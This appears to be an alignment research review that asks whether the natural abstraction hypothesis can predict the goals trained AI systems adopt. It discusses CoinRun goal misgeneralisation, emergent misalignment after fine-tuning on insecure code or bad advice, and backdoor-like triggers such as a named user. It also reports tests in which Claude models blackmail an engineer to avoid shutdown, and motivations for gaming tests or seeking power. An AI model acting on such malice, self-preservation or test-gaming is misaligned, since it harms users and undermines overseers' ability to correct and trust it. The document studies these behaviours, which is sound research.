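| 50% | 56% | 2.22 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 12.5% | 3 | 0 |

With 2% random levels, the coin's column and the wall's column are both still good approximate natural latents, and each determines the other to within 0.18 bits. By this measure they are almost the same concept, even though adding the random levels had a large effect on the real agents. The 0.18 bits is an average over all levels, so for the random levels alone it guarantees only an error of at most 0.18/0.02, or about 9 bits. This bound is uninformative because the coin's column contains only 3 bits.

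The calculation has so far left out the reward. Let R be the column where the agent receives it, so R = C in every level. In the original training levels, adding R changes nothing, because R, C and W are all equal. With 2% random levels, the coin's column is an exact natural latent over C and R, while the wall's column has an error of about 0.18 bits on each condition. This fits the experiment, but natural latents aren't needed to explain it, because the coin is also the better choice for any learner that has to predict the reward accurately. We also can't tell from the calculation whether a particular network will respond to an advantage of 0.18 bits. The agents in the cheese maze, for example, needed much larger changes to their training levels.

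### Which wider distribution?

The theory can separate the coin from the wall if we divide the screen more finely. Suppose each object covers two patches of the screen, and the coin and wall move independently. The two coin patches then have a natural latent, the coin's column, and the two wall patches have another, the wall's column. The four patches together have no natural latent, because only a constant could be worked out from each patch alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the two coin patches always agree. To find both concepts, we need levels in which the objects move independently and a grouping that keeps each object's patches together.

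*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* requires a latent to stay natural as the proportions of a mixture change. If we mix original and random levels and look only at the coin patches, the coin's column remains natural in any proportion, while the wall's column fails once random levels make up a sizeable share. The requirement therefore distinguishes the coin from the wall, but only because someone put random levels in the mixture. Mixing levels with different background colours would not have separated them. Designers who know that the coin might move can include random levels in the mixture, but they could equally well include them in training.

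One could instead apply the hypothesis to the world at large, where coins and walls are usually apart. It would then predict that a learner with broad experience has both concepts. That prediction is about what the learner knows, not which object it will pursue, and it doesn't apply to a network that has only seen CoinRun.

A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* worried that several concepts might fit the same natural latent but function very differently, leaving designers unable to specify the one they meant. The simplified CoinRun has this problem, because a single distribution gives a single latent that fits both "coin" and "wall". Another suggestion in the discussion was to compare distributions by what would happen if someone intervened. Moving the coin would separate the two concepts, but the original training levels contain no examples of this.

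### The choice of variables

Even with the right distribution, deriving a prediction from the theory would take several more steps. *Natural Abstractions* lists most of them, and Wentworth replied to each item on the list.

All the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the positions share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers may share no information.

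For example, suppose the centre is at −2 or +2 with equal probability, and the first particle is one unit to the right or left of the second, also with equal probability. The first particle is then at 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 or −2.5, and each of these positions determines where the second one is. The system has an exact natural latent of two bits when it is described by the particles' positions, but only the empty one when it is described by centre and signed distance.

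The same change of variables reverses the CoinRun result. If we describe a level by the wall's column W and the gap G = W − C, the gap is always zero in training, so W and G share no information and the three-bit latent disappears. In the test they share about 0.70 bits because, for example, a wall near the left edge rules out a large positive gap.

Wentworth replied that the universe provides a strongly preferred division because things interact locally. He said that variables blending the states of five distant patches of space make little sense, and that an agent's senses wouldn't normally blend them either. People can still describe each local patch in different ways, but he argued that their choice doesn't affect the natural abstractions. One critic answered that a centre of mass also blends distant things and is a reasonable variable. Many small local changes of description can also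 add up to a global one if they overlap.

Locality is a good reason to describe the *screen* using C and W rather than W and G. It is less clear that locality determines which variables a network uses internally. A network that plays a platform game may well represent distances between objects, because it needs them to time its jumps.

### Finite systems and scale

Soares, who shares Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, reviewed the mathematics in 2023 after questioning Wentworth about it at length. His main objection was to a theorem that distant variables become independent given the information that resampling conserves. The theorem needs infinitely many variables, and Soares found a case in which large finite systems did not approach the infinite result. He could not see what the theorem implied about windows, for example, since the world contains only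 finitely many of them.

Soares complained that Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity but broke down for finite systems, the reverse of many equations physicists use. He considered this fatal to the theorem as it stood, though he thought a repair was plausible. Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how difficult finite systems would be. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they wrote that the new framework handled approximation well and that this had been a major missing piece. The CoinRun table gives their claim some support, since it reports definite errors for a small system.

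Even with a theory that works at finite distances, someone still has to choose the distance, since a gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell describe a case where the choice is clear. Suppose that after T steps of some process, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and everything else is thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. But if different parts become scrambled at very different times, each choice of T gives a different latent.

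In CoinRun, the positions of the coin and the wall change from level to level, while how jumps work and what enemies do stay the same. This fits the fact that the agents' skills carried over. But the coin was also beside the wall in all 100,000 training levels, so persistence alone doesn't distinguish that regularity from the rules of jumping, and nothing in the training levels shows that it is the one that will fail.

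### Encoding

The theorems compare how much information two latents contain, not how a learner stores it. They therefore treat a message and a one-way permutation of it as the same latent, even though nobody can feasibly reverse the permutation. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that people who say two minds share a concept mean that translating between the minds is fairly easy. Information theory alone cannot express that claim, though versions that account for limited computing power might help.

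Encoding affects generalisation even when translation is easy. Suppose one network stores the shared column as a number from 1 to 8 and moves until its own column matches. Another has a table with eight entries and a memorised route for each. Both store the same three bits, and both perform perfectly in training. If a level has a ninth column, the first network can probably still solve it, but the second has no entry for it. The format of the coordinates similarly affected generalisation in the networks that learned planetary orbits.

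Soares raised a related problem. Even if distant things share little information, a learner has to extract it from what it observes, and there may be no short or computationally easy way to do so. In the case of a gear there is, because averaging the velocities of the atoms in a patch gives its speed. Soares thought the central question was why the world so often allows summaries like this, and he found that one of Wentworth's theorems assumed they exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had not paid it enough attention.

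He also agreed completely with the critics about encoding and said he had spent most of the previous month on the problem. The later translation theorem does not solve it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### One latent or many concepts

A list of possible goals needs separate entries, but the mathematics defines all the shared information at once. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the mathematics does not discuss smaller abstractions within that information. It therefore cannot rule out entries that mix a gear's speed with its temperature.

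The simplified CoinRun has the same difficulty. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight columns into groups, such as "left half" and "right half", or "the last column" and "all the others". Each defines a redundant latent, since the coin's column and the wall's column both reveal which group the level belongs to. Only the finest grouping, with every column separate, is also a mediator. So the natural latent is the exact column, but an agent might have a coarser concept, such as "near the right-hand edge", and play almost as well.

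Someone could find smaller concepts by looking for natural latents over different pieces of the world, as in the example with the coin and wall patches. The concepts they found would then depend on which pieces they chose. A 64 by 64 screen has 4,096 pixels and therefore 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible groups of pixels, so the theory would also need a rule for which groups to examine.

### What training selects

None of these theorems is about training. Wentworth hopes for "selection theorems", which would show that a certain kind of pressure, such as natural selection or a training method, produces systems with a certain property. In 2023 he basically agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that no such theorem yet supported universality, and he and Lorell have since offered only an intuitive argument. Predicting goals would require two such theorems, one showing that training produces the natural abstractions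 and another showing which of them becomes the goal.

Kosoy thinks the hypothesis needs learning theory. If the claim is that all minds *learn* the same abstractions, researchers should study which abstractions a learner can acquire, how many examples it needs and how much computation this takes. Kosoy has also conjectured that two agents of a certain kind, with access to similar information about the same universe, would eventually reach similar beliefs. But Kosoy adds that the agreement would be about what the world is like, not about how the agents structure their beliefs, and natural abstraction seems to require both.

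Learning theory could help predict what a network will pursue in CoinRun. If 2% of 100,000 levels place the coin at random, then in the simplified game about 1,750 levels have the coin and the wall in different columns. A useful theorem would estimate how many such levels a given network must train on before it pursues the coin. That number would depend on the network and its training method as well as on the game.

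Wentworth had resisted a similar proposal in an earlier discussion, arguing that a proof that a learner *can* acquire certain abstractions efficiently would not show that many different learners *do*. This is correct, but even if different learners do converge on the same abstractions, that alone isn't enough to predict a goal. He accepted that nobody yet knew definitively whether a wide variety of learners would use the abstractions his mathematics defined. He expected to settle this with a tool that could read the abstractions out of trained networks, and thought proofs would soon follow.

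Soares guessed that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind pays attention to will depend heavily on its design, training and objectives. A complete list of natural abstractions would then be far from enough to predict which ones a particular mind would use.

Wentworth and his critics disagreed less about these gaps than about how to close them. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted more precise statements and worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the right ideas quickly, and that formalising the wrong ones would waste effort. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but the details he was still unsure about were the hardest to measure. One critic later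 wrote that they stood by the criticisms and that Wentworth's writing had been far more optimistic than their own view.

### What a refutable prediction would contain

Wentworth has made at least one prediction that an observation could refute. In the dialogue *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, he claims that the kinds of high-level structure that suit fluid flow should be among the kinds that words and short phrases refer to. If researchers found a natural way to describe fluids that matched no noun, verb, adjective or short phrase, it would disprove at least one version of the hypothesis, and one that he thinks is probably true. This is a prediction about types of concepts. A comparable prediction about a trained system's goal would have to specify, before the test:

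- The learner: its design, its training method and the situations it trains on.
- The variables and scale: how to divide what the learner observes, and how far away or how much later information must still be useful.
- The candidates: a list of separate concepts, calculated by a stated procedure, with a rule for applying each one in situations where they disagree.
- The selection rule: which candidate will become the goal, and what about the training favours it.
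- The result: what the system will do after a named shift, how often, and which outcome would count as a failure.

For CoinRun, a specific prediction might be that when the coin and the end of the level are in different places, the agent will run past the coin to the end in at least 90% of levels. If it did so in only 60%, the prediction would be wrong.

The prediction would also have to depend on the hypothesis. Someone who had never heard of natural abstractions could predict the same behaviour in CoinRun, because moving right and avoiding obstacles was enough to win every training level. A better test would use levels that run from right to left. An agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level should go left, and one that had only learned to move right should not.

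## What experiments show about how trained goals spread

Language models are a better test of these ideas than CoinRun, because learning to predict text should already have taught them most of the concepts a goal could attach to. Researchers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) and see how far the new behaviour spreads.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is older than all the language-model experiments below, but the teams that ran them were not testing it. Anyone who now asks what it would have predicted already knows the results, and can easily give it too much credit. The same problem applies to its rivals, with one partial exception.

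### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when insecure code was framed as educational. According to Turner, Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication had not expected the effect.

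Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. In the earlier experiments, another language model had written the bad answers, and their wording might have passed on some of that model's malicious traits. Misalignment still spread with reinforcement learning, although a reward is only a number and carries far less information of this kind.

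Political views can spread in a similar way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers, and its views shifted on topics far from economics (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*).

The exact rates in this research warrant some caution, because *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that just lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment.

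The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with either a broad or a narrow effect. Someone applying it in advance could have argued for a broad effect because "malicious person" is a useful concept for predicting text, while "helpful person who sabotages only code" looks like an artificial variation on it, much like "trees with an even number of branches". But they could also have argued for a narrow effect, because "code with security holes" is a concept that people use and a large language model surely has it. A preference for simple rules is also compatible with both effects. "Be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious only when writing code", but "write insecure code" is short too if the rule doesn't need to spell out the model's normal behaviour everywhere else.

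Wang and colleagues explain the result in terms of personas. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning strengthens those that make the training answers more probable. Suppose a model initially gives a villain a probability of one in a million, and an otherwise ordinary assistant who sabotages code one in a billion. If each insecure answer is twice as probable from either of these characters as from an ordinary assistant, the villain becomes as probable as the ordinary assistant after about 20 answers. But even after all 6,000 answers, the villain is 1,000 times as probable as the code saboteur, because the two fit the data equally well and differ only in their starting probabilities.

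This would also explain the educational control, since an ordinary helpful assistant would write insecure code for a lesson on security. But the explanation is after the fact, and its starting probabilities are invented. A prediction would require a way to measure them.

### One direction or several?

If fine-tuning strengthens a single concept of malice, researchers should be able to find that concept inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. It also distinguished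 every misaligned model in the main experiments, whether trained on bad code or bad advice, from the aligned ones.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They traced the features to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination.

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity accounts for emergent misalignment. They calculated this direction as the average difference between the model's activity during misaligned and aligned answers. Models they had fine-tuned on different bad advice gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) adds some support. Fine-tuning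 restricted to one direction removed about half of a model's bias towards harmless tasks, though less restricted fine-tuning removed far more.

The agreement has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Even rewriting the same medical advice as code reduced the similarity to 0.46 in another model. A model that had learned bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

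These results are hard to reconcile with one concept of malice that every kind of bad behaviour activates. The toxic persona feature is better evidence for a shared concept, because it was active after training on code and after training on advice, but the two teams used different models and different ways of finding directions. In any case, agreement between fine-tuned copies of one model doesn't show that different learners would agree, because the copies all inherited the same concepts.

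Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closer to testing different learners. They fine-tuned five models, including one that isn't a transformer, to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, and measured how often they did the same in others. Let p be the rate in the training field, q the rate in another field, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then, approximately,

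Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where α and β depend on the pair of fields but are roughly the same for all five models. When the team used four models to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

This regularity fits the idea that different learners divide up the world in the same way. But all five models learned from similar human text before the team fine-tuned them on the same examples, so the shared-data objection applies here too. The hypothesis also would not have predicted how much it matters which layers are trained. For unsafe answers that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the rate of unsafe answers in medicine rises from 50% to 84%, and the rate in do-it-yourself advice starts at 16%, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about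 36% with the first slope but only to about 26% with the second.

Li and colleagues predict the spread without a list of concepts, by measuring how far each of 822 test questions was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, though the pattern held in many layers. If the model had switched to a single goal that applied equally everywhere, one would not expect the effect to decline gradually with distance. When the team told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, they found no consistent decline.

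### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner asked why fine-tuning a model only on bad medical advice makes it misaligned in general. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of such advice, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to confine the effect to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the data was bad. To stop the spread completely, they had to dilute the bad medical advice so much that the model gave it less than 5% of the time.

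They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow behaviour, just as the CoinRun network could learn to pursue the coin. But when the team removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

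The general solution was better by each of their measures. It fitted the *medical* training data more closely, needed a smaller change to the model's parameters, and lost less accuracy when they added random noise to that change.

One reader was puzzled that general malice should be better at giving bad medical advice than a policy designed for that purpose. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow policy has to recognise medical questions, and that rare failures to do so add a lot to its loss. A model's loss on an answer is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that answer. Suppose the narrow policy recognises 95% of medical questions, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 when it does and 0.001 when it doesn't. Its average loss is about 0.80 bits. A general policy that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 has a lower average loss, about 0.74 bits, even though it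 gives that answer a lower probability on average.

The reader replied that models recognise medical questions very well and could lean towards "yes" when in doubt. The objection is fair, and the researchers had not tested their explanation. A related suggestion was that changing a model's personality is easier than teaching it to behave differently depending on the question, because a conditional rule has to link particular inputs to particular outputs.

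*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 training schedules, on one model and dataset, as possible ways round the problem. None improved general behaviour without raising the training loss.

The natural abstraction hypothesis could explain why the model had a broad concept of malice. A person who gives harmful medical advice on purpose is more likely than most to give harmful financial advice too, so the concept helps predict text about many subjects. But Soligo and Turner measured the change needed in a model that already had this concept. Their result is direct evidence that training favours small changes, but only indirect evidence about why the model had the concept, which they leave as an open question.

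### Old names for birds

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) includes a harmless experiment of the same kind. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in models with public parameters. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment.

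With hindsight, "the 19th century" looks like a plausible natural latent. The spelling, technology and social attitudes in a text all help to date it, and its date explains much of why they go together. Old bird names are evidence of an early date, and a model that shifts its estimate of the date will change the other features as well. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model didn't just learn "obsolete bird names", which is also a good concept, or why the effect was so much weaker in other models that were also trained on a great deal of 19th-century writing.

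Clarke and colleagues changed how strongly the persona appeared without changing the old names. In their version, every request for an old name came from a user called Michael. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for everyone else stayed low.

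They explain this with a simple regression. Let t = 1 if a request is for a bird name, m = 1 if it comes from Michael, and let

s = at + bm

be the strength of the old-fashioned style. In the first dataset, t and m are always 1, so the data determine only the sum a + b. On their account, training gives most of the credit to the task, and since general questions are not requests for birds, the style rarely appears in them. The added examples have t = 1, m = 0 and no old-fashioned style, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to explain the rest.

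The model presumably had the same concept of the 19th century in both versions. The added examples changed which feature of the request the model learned to associate with that concept, much as moving the coin in a few levels changed what CoinRun agents learned to pursue. Predicting the result would have required knowing the contrasts in the training data as well as the model's concepts.

### Good behaviour that stays narrow

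Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good behaviour often doesn't spread as readily as bad. This is evidence against the idea that broad lessons are always easier to learn than narrow ones. In fictional tests where a model could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's Claude family of language models, misbehaved 22% of the time.

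The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation. This training set of 30 million tokens, or word fragments, reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on new answers in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. However, training on these near copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

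A much smaller and less similar dataset contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on it matched the improvement from the large set of near copies and gave the best overall result of the models compared in the audits. When the team skipped a final quality step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

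Giving reasons in the training data was not always enough to make a model's behaviour generalise, since the larger set of near copies also gave reasons and did not help in the audits. The advice dataset differed both in its situations and in how the team produced it, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the near copies, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained without the near copies.

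The natural abstraction hypothesis does not obviously explain this difference between good and bad behaviour, since "conscientious assistant" seems at least as natural a concept as "villain". The difference may arise because examples of good behaviour teach a model less. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so another example of good behaviour carries only −log₂ 0.78, or about 0.36 bits of surprise. An answer the model would give one time in a thousand carries about 10 bits. Good behaviour can also spread quickly when a model has recently lost it. Wang and colleagues largely restored their insecure-code model with fewer than 200 examples of correct health advice.

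Personas may also explain how trained behaviour spreads. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a different name. Good behaviour had apparently attached to the character "Claude" more than to AI systems in general. When the team trained a model on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. This fits the idea that broad concepts spread behaviour, but nobody could have predicted from the hypothesis alone that "Claude" would be the relevant concept in one case and "AI" in the other.

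### Guessing goals from simplicity

The best-known alternative is that training favours simple functions. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* examines whether this idea could have predicted the goals that agents learned in three small environments. It argues that training should favour goals that fix fewer parameters, because more settings of the network are compatible with them. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of possible settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to land on the surface.

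In one of these environments, the agent collects apples on a grid while five monsters chase it, and picks up shields for protection. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone. This fits a preference for simplicity, because "collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples". In another environment, the agent cuts down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It first learned to cut any tree it could, and later to cut only when more than six remained. This fits a preference for simplicity early in training, although the reward eventually led the agent to the more complex rule.

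The essay offers all three explanations after the fact. For CoinRun, it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", which makes the first seem clearly simpler. But "go to the coin" would also have earned full reward, and it isn't obviously more complex than going to the end. The essay proposes experiments to measure how many parameters each goal constrains, but its contributors had no time to run them. One reader suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

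Simplicity also has several meanings. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that does the same thing as the network from the number of parameters the network uses. He warns against a third use, in which "simple" means "probable in advance", because simplicity then explains nothing. He also argues that a model which already has a concept needs very few extra parameters to adopt it as a goal, on a rough estimate no more than about 50 out of a trillion.

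With differences this small, predicting goals from simplicity alone gives strange results. In Carlsmith's example, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model might adopt it after training that had nothing to do with hydrogen. He doubts this, and the experiments on language models give him some support. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers, and models trained on old bird names answered as if they were in the 19th century, so the new behaviour was at least related to the training data.

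Measured in this way, simplicity is no longer a clear rival to natural abstractions. Learning a goal takes a smaller change if the model already has the concept, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts models will have. The general solution that Soligo and Turner found was simpler, because it needed a smaller change, and arguably more natural. None of the results here clearly favours natural abstractions over simplicity. The agreement between the five models in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because different functions could have been simple for different designs. But the models may share a bias towards the same simple functions.

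### Predicting goals from what training rewards

*The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025) argues that training strengthens a motivation, meaning a pattern inside the AI that favours actions leading to some result, to the extent that those actions earn reward. For example, if 5% of a coding agent's tests are wrong, an agent that wants to pass tests can earn more reward than one that wants to write correct code, so training favours wanting to pass tests, just as flawed ratings favour flattery.

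Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. An AI may want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It may want something it can get only after training, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a way to get there. Or it may have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Selection alone does not predict which of these an AI will have, and they can lead to very different behaviour after training. Besides selection, the essay includes a "prior" that covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely, such as simplicity and what the model learned from human text. The essay mentions natural abstractions as one possible reason the intended motivation might start with an advantage.

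The model's explanation of the emergent misalignment experiments therefore depends mostly on its vaguest component. When Wang and colleagues rewarded bad health advice, a language model that was malicious about everything could earn the same reward as one that was malicious only about health, so selection would not have favoured either.

The essay better predicts the findings of *Teaching Claude Why*, which appeared five months later. It warned that developers who train an AI on close copies of their tests might give it a new drive to behave well in tests. Kutasov and colleagues later reported that such training improved test results but not audit results. Unlike the other predictions, this one came before the results, but it is only a partial exception because the essay already cited Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a likely example.

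The essay accepts that its approach may fail if what an AI learns early in training strongly affects what it learns later. A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model*, adds that the most important omission is how an AI's motivations may change when it reflects on them.

### How to separate naturalness from simplicity

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to vary how natural a concept is while keeping the function the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave language models different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples, and the models generalised to different values. The simplicity of the functions alone cannot explain this, since the models and the examples were the same. But the documents described the values directly, so the experiment does not test whether the structure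 of the world makes some goals more likely.

A more direct test could use small networks and artificial pictures. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. Each picture has 21 patches and a small mark in the corner, all either red or blue. The mark's colour is random. Before the networks learn any goal, they learn to restore pictures from noisy copies, in one of three worlds:

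- Shared cause: each picture has a hidden colour, and each patch shows it with 90% probability. Any ten patches reveal the hidden colour about 99.9% of the time, and the patches are independent once it is known. It is therefore a good natural latent, and it almost always matches the majority colour.
- Independent patches: each patch is red or blue at random. A picture still has a majority colour, but this is no longer a natural latent because the patches share no information.
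- Taught concept: the patches are again random, but the networks also learn to report the majority colour from labelled examples.

All the networks then receive the same further training, which rewards choosing correctly between a red door and a blue door. In every picture, 19 of the 21 patches have the same colour as the mark, so "follow the majority" and "follow the mark" earn the same reward. In the test, the majority and the mark have different colours. The table shows each theory's prediction of how often networks will follow the majority, compared with networks that saw independent patches.

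| Theory | Shared cause | Taught concept |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of the function alone | No difference | No difference |
| Simplicity given the network's concepts | More often | More often |
| Natural abstractions alone | More often | No difference |

The behavioural selection model predicts nothing here without a more specific prior, because both rules earn the same reward. The taught networks might also follow the majority only because they have practised reporting it, so researchers should teach them to report the mark as well.

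The experiment should include several network designs, because the hypothesis is about a wide range of learners. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference counts. If a shared cause changed the result by less than, say, ten percentage points in most designs, that would be evidence against using natural abstractions to predict goals. If the taught networks followed the majority as often as the shared-cause networks did, that would suggest that a goal can attach to any concept a network has, whether it found the concept in the structure of the world or learned it from labels.
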